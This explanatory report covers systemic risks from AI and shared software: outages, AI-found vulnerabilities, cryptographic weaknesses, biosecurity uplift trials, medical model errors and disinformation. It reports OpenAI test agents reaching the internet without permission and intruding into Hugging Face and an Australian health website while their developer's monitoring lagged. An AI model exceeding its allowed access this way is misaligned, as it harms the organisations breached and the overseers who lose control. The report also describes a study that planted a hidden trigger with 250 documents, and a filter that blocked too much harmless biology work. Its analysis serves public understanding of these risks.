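The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, one of the largest computer outages in history, gives a baseline for how far a fault can spread without AI or an attacker. CrowdStrike, an American company, sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and updates itself frequently. At 04:09 UTC, it sent out a faulty file that made Windows crash. The computers restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the file had already disabled 8.5 million computers.

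That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found disruptions that day at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe over the internet, though CrowdStrike disputed their method. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies. China had few problems because few organisations there used CrowdStrike.

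Because a computer that cannot start normally cannot download a correction, technicians had to go to many of the machines, start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected computers were working again after six days and about 99% after ten. Repair took this long even though the company knew the cause within hours and published instructions the same day, no attacker was interfering, and the data on the disks was intact.

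An attacker can remove those advantages. In June 2017, the NotPetya attack spread from a doctored update to Ukrainian accounting software and made the computers it reached unusable. The US government put the worldwide cost at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network. It recovered quickly only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one of those servers before the attack.

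### From one fault to many countries

Shared software can make essential services fail at the same time without making each one fail more often. It may even make failures rarer, since a large supplier can afford better security than a hospital can. Suppose each of ten hospitals in a region loses its computers for one day in a hundred years, on average. If they fail on different days, the other nine can take the patients. If all ten use the same product and it is the only cause of failure, each hospital still loses one day in a hundred years, but all ten lose the same day and ambulances have nowhere else to go.

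Rented servers create the same problem, often without the customer's knowledge. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted several British banks and the website of the British tax authority. Customers in London were affected because their bank's systems, or those of one of its suppliers, depended on computers in Virginia.

AI models are becoming another shared supply. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, every customer lost it on the same day. A hospital that used such a model to draft letters could go back to typing them, but one that used it to sort emergency patients would have been in more trouble if it no longer had staff trained to do that. Customers also share a model's mistakes. If an update makes a model misread a certain kind of alarm, every control room that relies on it may miss that alarm. The error is harder to notice than a crash because the computers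 keep running.

From there, a failure can spread to organisations that never used the faulty product. If a city loses power, its mobile phone masts run on batteries for a few hours and its hospitals on diesel for perhaps a few days. Once the masts fail, shops cannot take card payments and the power company has trouble reaching its repair crews. Water pumps without generators stop, which can leave hospitals without water. A neighbouring country that shares the electricity grid can lose power too, even if none of its companies bought the software.

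Attacks, unlike faulty updates, have been limited by the need for skilled people to break into each organisation. AI agents reduce that need. At the prices AISI measured, a thousand runs of its simulated attack on a company network would cost between about $1,200 and $85,000, depending on the model. Many attempts on real networks would fail, but an attacker who can afford a thousand doesn't need most of them to succeed.

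In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations such as hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or protection against attacks, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. In June, officials from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, who have no such interest, had also warned that attacks may be months rather than years away, as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported.

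### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the following morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

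The number of flaws covered by Microsoft's monthly security releases has jumped similarly. The releases covered about 100 flaws on average before June 2026, according to figures from Cisco's security research unit, Talos, in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). The September release covered 975 and the October release 1,415. Microsoft rated 85 of the October flaws critical, and attackers had already used one of the 1,415.

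The flaws were already there, and once Microsoft has fixed one, it no longer endangers anyone who installs the fix, so a higher count is not bad in itself. But AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the work that follows. The software's maintainers have to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else, and then every user has to install it.

The best public evidence of the gap comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which since April 2026 has given selected partners a powerful model, Mythos, to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and publishes a running record. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by early November the record held 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked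 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the record but only 15 fixes.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a better ratio, with 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about one in eight. Some reports are also wrong. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Wrong reports still take up maintainers' time, though, and even at one in eight, most of the flaws remain open.

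Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. A deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but if details become public at the deadline even without a fix, they will also help attackers.

So far, attackers have exploited few of the flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and finds it stable. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a share of about 1% in July for flaws that AI discovered. These low shares are the best evidence against alarm, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so a stable share still means twice as many exploited flaws. Other counts show smaller increases. Talos found that the US government added 37% more flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws than a year earlier, while recorded flaws rose by 105%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months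 of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025. The definitions of exploitation clearly differ, but the number of exploited flaws is rising on every count.

Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to faster attacks on flaws that suppliers have already fixed. They think attackers may be using AI to work out the flaws from the fixes, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. How quickly users install fixes therefore matters more. A software company can update its own servers in a day, but a hospital may have to wait until it can take a scanner out of use, and a water utility may own equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports.

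### The Hugging Face and Australian intrusions

The two best-documented intrusions by AI agents in 2026 did little damage, but they show how long an intrusion can go unnoticed. On 9 July, agents that OpenAI was testing reached an outside computer belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Over the next few days they got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets and one database among what they reached. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services.

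People worldwide download models and code from Hugging Face, so an altered file there could have spread much as NotPetya did. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, but Dubach notes that the agents may still have had the access to make one.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, contained it and reported it to the police. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, ten days after its agents first reached an outside company, and its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. One OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. According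 to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner.

Australia took much longer to find out that an OpenAI agent had got into the systems behind a public website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, while Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, dates it to June. The agent reached both restricted and public files, but the exposed material was aggregate data and file names, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. OpenAI and the government both said no patient records were involved.

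Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach. The government learned of it on 10 September, when OpenAI emailed a department's general address. The government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing 12 days later. It then closed the website, moved the data to more secure systems and began an inquiry.

| | CrowdStrike outage | Hugging Face | Australian health statistics |
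|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19 July 2024 | 9 July 2026 | June or 18 July 2026 |
| Who noticed first | Customers, as their computers crashed | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Affected organisation learned the cause | Same day | 20 or 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learned the cause | Same day | 21 July | 23 September |

A quiet intrusion is harder to notice than an outage. In Australia, at least 54 days passed before the government learned of one, and no international rule set a deadline for telling it. An agent trying to destroy data would have had plenty of time. The delay would probably be longer in a deliberate attack, because a criminal would not tell the victims what had happened, whereas OpenAI eventually did.

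### Cryptographic knowledge that nobody can withdraw

A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data and proves who sent it, is harder to repair than many software flaws, which users can fix within weeks by installing an update. Banks use cryptography to protect payments, and computers use digital signatures to check that an update comes from its supplier. Anyone who could forge those signatures could send a malicious update to all of a supplier's customers and reach as many computers as CrowdStrike did by accident.

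In July 2026, researchers using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature method, and another against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found more serious weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

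They did not name the affected methods. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Much of the internet relies on those two families. The companies and the US National Security Agency (NSA) want organisations to move quickly to post-quantum methods. These use different mathematics, and cryptographers designed them to withstand future quantum computers. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call.

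Outside experts were calmer. They saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to change encryption methods quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Because the details are secret, nobody outside a small group can tell how urgent the change is. This makes it hard for a government to decide whether to spend money on replacing its cryptography or on other needs, such as hospital generators.

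The companies have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures can delay the spread of the knowledge, but probably not for long, because the weaknesses are in mathematics that anyone can study and two laboratories have already found such weaknesses independently. Others may well do the same, particularly if models of similar ability become available for download.

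Even a quick switch to new encryption methods does not protect copies of messages that someone has already made. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A stolen bank password is worthless once the customer changes it, but a diplomatic cable or a medical history may still be sensitive in 20 years, so the harm can be prevented only before someone intercepts the data.

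*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues that laboratories should keep looking for such weaknesses. It supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by responsible researchers might let others find the weaknesses first. Cryptographers also come to trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that.

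The timing also favours continued research. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green observed that organisations are replacing their cryptography anyway, so this is a good moment to find out which new methods fail (quoted in Willison, 2026). HAWK, for example, is a proposed method, and rejecting a method at that stage is far easier than replacing it once it is in use.

Goldwasser's argument about research is convincing, but it does not settle who should have access to a model that can do that research. A laboratory can search for weaknesses with a closed model and warn defenders privately. If it published the model's weights, anyone could run the same search, and defenders would lose their head start. The head start also needs to be long enough for defenders to act. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace the cryptography in their own systems several years from now, but have moved this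 up to the first half of 2027. A water utility in a poor country, with old equipment and no specialist staff, will probably need much longer.

### What defenders gain

AI also removes opportunities for attack. Attackers can no longer use the flaws Microsoft fixed in October against updated computers, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Talos expects the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, 2026 and the next few years are the dangerous period, and software may be safer afterwards than ever before.

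Fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Formal verification can rule out a whole type of flaw by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Such proofs used to take specialists years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Since many products include the same libraries, a proof about one library can protect users in every country where those products run. Each proof covers only the property it states, and it would not stop an employee from giving away a password or a supplier from sending out a bad configuration file.

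These gains go first to organisations that can install updates quickly. A company with a large security team may end up safer, while a small hospital that updates once a year faces easier attacks on flaws that are now public. A global average, such as VulnCheck's 1.4%, cannot show this difference.

### Which outcomes nobody can repair

Most outages are expensive but temporary. CrowdStrike's customers lost billions of dollars, but their computers were working again after several days. A similar failure becomes irreversible under fairly specific conditions.

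| Outcome | Usual remedy | When it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Computers stop but data survives | Restart or reinstall | Someone dies before the service returns |
| Attackers erase data | Restore a copy | No separate copy survives |
| Attackers steal data | Change passwords and keys | The data stays sensitive and cannot be changed |
| Equipment breaks | Use a spare or order a new one | A replacement takes longer than people can manage without it |
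| Businesses lose money | Insurance, loans or state aid | The business fails first |

Death is the clearest example of irreversible harm, and a cyberattack has already contributed to at least one. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London, forcing the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death. The attackers never touched any medical equipment. An attack that disrupts many hospitals at once would probably be more dangerous for each patient, because the hospitals could not send patients to one another.

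Even a rich country can lose data permanently. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. An attacker who spends weeks inside a network can find and erase the backups first, so the best protection is a copy kept disconnected from the network.

Physical damage is rarer, because an attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the computers that control it. But it has happened. Around 2010, the Stuxnet program destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most broken equipment can be replaced, so the loss is mainly money and time. Large power transformers are harder to replace, because manufacturers build them to order and buyers have recently waited two years or more. A country with a spare would face an expensive repair, but a small island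 that lost its only two transformers would be short of electricity for years, which would be practically irreversible for its hospitals and water supply.

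## How AI could cause lasting harm to public health

AI could help cause an outbreak of infectious disease by giving more people the skill to start one. Technicians can end most software failures by repairing the computers, but that would not stop a disease, which would keep spreading whatever happened to the person who released it. AI could also do lasting harm without an outbreak or bad intent, if many hospitals or millions of patients rely on a model that makes the same mistake everywhere.

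Nearly all the evidence on deliberate misuse comes from tests. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

### How a delay multiplies an outbreak

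Suppose a disease has a reproduction number of 2, meaning that each infected person infects two others on average, and each round of infection takes five days. One infected person then leads to 2 new infections on day 5, 64 on day 30 and 1,024 on day 50. A health department that can trace the contacts of 100 new patients at a time could cope if it noticed the outbreak on day 30, but not on day 50, when it would have 16 times as many new patients.

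If the reproduction number is *R* and each round takes *g* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies new infections by *R* to the power *d*/*g*. The doubling time is *g* × ln 2 / ln *R*. If *R* is 3 instead of 2, the doubling time falls from 5 days to about 3.2, and the same 20-day delay multiplies new infections by 81. A higher *R* also requires stricter countermeasures. The outbreak shrinks only if they prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections, which is half when *R* is 2 and two-thirds when *R* is 3.

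Real outbreaks are less regular. Many die out by chance while they are small, and growth slows as people stay at home or become immune. Some dangerous agents barely spread between people. But an outbreak that does spread can meet every condition for prevention, because it can kill people, grow beyond control and cross borders with travellers before anyone notices it. The International Health Regulations oblige states to report certain outbreaks, but states can do so only after detecting them.

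### What written tests show

AI models have outscored specialists on written virology questions since 2025. The best-known set, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, and 57 virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. An answer is correct only if it identifies every true statement in a list, so scores are low. Experts scored 21.1%, even though they could look things up. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's score as 52%, level with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, while experts scored 31%.

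Such scores show that a model can often diagnose a problem that an expert has described precisely. A novice may miss the problem, describe it badly or be unable to carry out the advice. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) focuses on this gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

Studies of novices provide partial evidence that AI could help people cause biological harm. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience in complex biology difficult written and computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models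 often did better alone than novices did using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a comparable experiment. Non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory plan involving a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of people without AI had succeeded, this would mean that about 54% of those with AI did, not 94%. That is still a large effect, but the experiment tested written plans rather than laboratory work.

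### What happened in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of practical skill, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that imitated the stages of making a virus. They received brief training in safety and in using AI models, but none in laboratory techniques.

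Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

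This is the best evidence that written scores exaggerate the danger, but it matters why the novices failed. Better models would help little if the novices lacked manual skill, but could help a lot if the problem was bad advice from the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the virology test, and the research institute RAND went through the participants' conversations and notebooks to find the cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice at a planning stage that needed no manual skill. The first analysis of one task had counted 56 people with AI as properly prepared, of whom 12 succeeded, or 21%. Only 29 had a workable plan, which raises the success rate at the practical stage to as much as 41%.

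Models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes, so a new trial might well show a larger effect. The 41% may overstate that effect, though, because the people who got the plan right despite bad advice were probably more able than the rest. Nobody has yet published a trial of that size with 2026 models.

Other evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot among staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, but the pilot was too small to settle the question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents without a human partner. The agents received records from 20 real research decisions and had to choose the next experiment. The best two met about 41% of the criteria. Their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it.

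### What developers conclude about the newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to produce plans for two demanding projects within 16 hours. Most participants said they could not have finished without the model, but graders have never rated any such plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below Anthropic's higher danger threshold, but objects that Anthropic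 has not made clear what result would cross it. This is a serious weakness in a threshold that Anthropic both sets and applies.

The UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI models, found that some of the barriers that limited risky research to trained specialists are eroding. But in its tests, models failed to complete a genetic design from start to finish. The institute says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, but it has published few details.

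Both published laboratory trials tested novices, so neither measured how much AI helps people with some training, who are already much closer to being able to do harm.

### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics point out that an attacker needs more than instructions. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still failed to make a working biological weapon. US authorities concluded that an experienced government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. Claims about AI's achievements can also be exaggerated. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) argues that a model credited with designing new viruses, which infect only bacteria, mostly reworked one that appeared many times in its training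 data.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, which many people have or can learn. This is a better answer to the argument that few people have the skill to start an epidemic than to the argument that few people want to, which remains true. Anthropic flagged five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which customers used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications, but did not claim that any of the customers meant harm.

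The rarity of people who want to cause an outbreak protects the public less as each person's chance of success rises. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in the world want to cause an outbreak and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, that figure rises only to 1.4%. If AI removes most of the difficulty, so that each has a 1 in 100 chance, it rises to 63%. The sceptics are probably right about the models in the 2025 trial. Their argument is much weaker for a model that can guide a beginner through every stage, and the trials so far do not show how close the latest models are to that.

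Restrictions also hinder vaccine research and disease surveillance, which rely on the same knowledge. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina expects AI to change how public health systems watch for outbreaks. In the earlier example, noticing an outbreak 20 days sooner would cut new infections by a factor of 16, whatever its origin. In August 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the filter was stopping too much harmless work. It still blocked requests in sensitive fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Biomedical organisations can apply for a version with fewer restrictions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). A university in a poor country may find it harder to pass the vetting than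 a well-known American one.

### Screening DNA orders

Checks on materials can stop an attacker even if the AI model has no safeguards left. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity.

Countries differ in how much of this they require by law. On 5 November 2026 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers, which must screen both orders and customers. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has not received enough money for the work. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the requirement to all buyers. A Senate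 bill from January 2026 would do so by regulating the suppliers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

| Place | Measure | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy, November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741, January 2026 | All gene synthesis providers, if it passes |
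| United Kingdom | Guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Companies selling synthetic DNA, if it passes |

According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the European Commission presented its proposal mainly as a way to strengthen the biotechnology industry. New Zealand is also working on rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will screen to keep American customers. That is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only at home has no such reason to screen, and an outbreak that begins with its product can still reach every other country.

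Screening is cheap compared with most restrictions on AI. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a UK estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and note that free screening software has lowered the cost. The benefit figure is necessarily rough because it depends on the likelihood of an event that has hardly ever happened. Coverage is the harder problem. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, writing for the funder Sentinel Bio, hope that by 2030 more than 80% of providers will screen both orders and customers, which could still leave up to a fifth that do not.

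Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the American policy because it makes misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one of many necessary measures. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to make or hold such weapons, but it has no inspectors and no specific provisions on DNA orders. A working group on strengthening the convention meets in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

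### When many patients rely on the same model

An AI model that gets a certain kind of case wrong can harm patients wherever people use it, while a doctor who makes the same mistake harms only their own patients. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Nobody has measured how many of them put off urgent treatment because of a wrong answer, but if one in 10,000 did, that would be 23,000 people a week.

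Measured error rates depend heavily on whether a model is tested alone or with people using it. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, University of Oxford researchers gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their normal sources. The biology novices in Zhang and colleagues' study also struggled to get results from a model that it could produce alone. The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users.

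Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a dedicated health product, on written cases in early 2026. It recommended less urgent care than doctors considered necessary in 52% of the emergencies. The cases were designed to be difficult, so the rate among real users could be much lower.

Many hospitals can also adopt the same faulty tool. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers checked a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 27,697 patients, it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The hospitals had bought the program, which was simpler than today's language models, before outsiders had tested it properly.

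Performance also varies by language. In a 2023 comparison, GPT-3.5's answers to health questions were correct about 18% less often in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. The gap has since narrowed for widely spoken languages, but OpenAI's o1 model still scored about 92% in English and 75% in Yoruba on a general exam in late 2024. Few published tests cover the latest models' medical advice in smaller languages. A serious problem in one of these languages would barely change the average error rate across all users.

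AI may also make patients safer. OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi in 2025. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no clear difference in how many patients recovered, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. But the clinics had few specialists to consult, so delaying a useful assistant there would also have harmed patients.

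### Harm that nobody connects to a model

Confirmed cases of harm are few. In 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Families have sued AI companies over users' deaths, but a lawsuit does not establish what caused a death.

The small number of cases is weak evidence of safety, because such errors are hard to see. Suppose a shared model causes 1,000 missed diagnoses a year in a country with 500 hospitals. Each hospital would have, on average, two more than usual, which its staff would put down to chance. Only someone who compared records from many hospitals would find the pattern. Even with ordinary software, finding an error can take years. In 2016, the British medicines regulator warned that a program used in about a third of England's general practices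 had been miscalculating some patients' risk of heart disease, possibly since 2009.

A developer can correct a faulty AI model in a day, but can't undo the treatment a patient missed because of it, and sometimes can't correct the patient's record. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that a medical transcription tool based on OpenAI's Whisper had transcribed about 7 million visits. Researchers had found that Whisper invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested, which were not made in hospitals. The tool's maker deleted the original audio, so doctors who doubted a transcript could not check it against the recording.

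Relying on a model can also weaken the skills of the people who would have to replace it. At four Polish centres, doctors examining the bowel without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that switches off a faulty model cannot expect its doctors to perform as well as they did before they started using it.

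## Whether damage to information can be undone

People can respond to an outbreak or a power cut only if they can find out what is happening. Information integrity means people can find accurate information and tell where it comes from. AI can damage it by producing large numbers of convincing falsehoods and by making genuine evidence harder to recognise.

Researchers disagree more about the danger to information than about the dangers to essential services and public health. Unlike crashed computers, the votes that a fake video changed cannot be counted, because voters also listen to speeches, the news and their friends. Persuasion is also a normal part of politics, so a chatbot that changes someone's mind has not necessarily harmed them. Governments that agree an epidemic is bad often disagree about which statements are false. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council in November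 2026 that AI-driven falsehoods had already fuelled polarisation and undermined trust in institutions. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is not even close to deciding elections.

### How AI can damage information

Foreign propagandists used to need writers fluent in the target country's language. A language model can write in dozens of languages and answer each reader individually, at almost no cost.

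AI can also fabricate recordings of real people. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a recording appeared on YouTube in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had left the race, seemed to endorse another candidate. Microsoft's analysts concluded that it was probably AI-made and attributed it to a group linked to the Chinese state. They said it was the first time they had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube removed the recording before many people had heard it, and the candidate Beijing opposed won. Many political fakes are made domestically. In Indonesia, according to NPR (2024), a party's deputy chairman posted a fake video of the dead dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates.

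Fake accounts can make a few people look like a crowd. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that an Israeli company, STOIC, had used OpenAI's models to write comments about India's election for such accounts. OpenAI cut off the Indian part of the operation within a day of its start and found little sign that real people had noticed it. OpenAI could cut it off only because STOIC was using a model that ran on OpenAI's servers.

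False material can also reach people through the AI models they consult, since models learn from web pages and many search the web before they answer. Pravda, a network of websites based in Moscow, published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern put a different set of questions to four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of the answers. They thought chatbots repeat such claims mostly when reliable sources have written little on the subject. If so, small countries and languages with few speakers are the most exposed.

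A search company can remove a false page from its results in a day, but a falsehood that a model learned in training is harder to remove. The developer also cannot correct copies of the model that people have already downloaded. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents were enough to give models of several sizes a hidden flaw, which made them produce nonsense after a certain phrase. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant a political belief.

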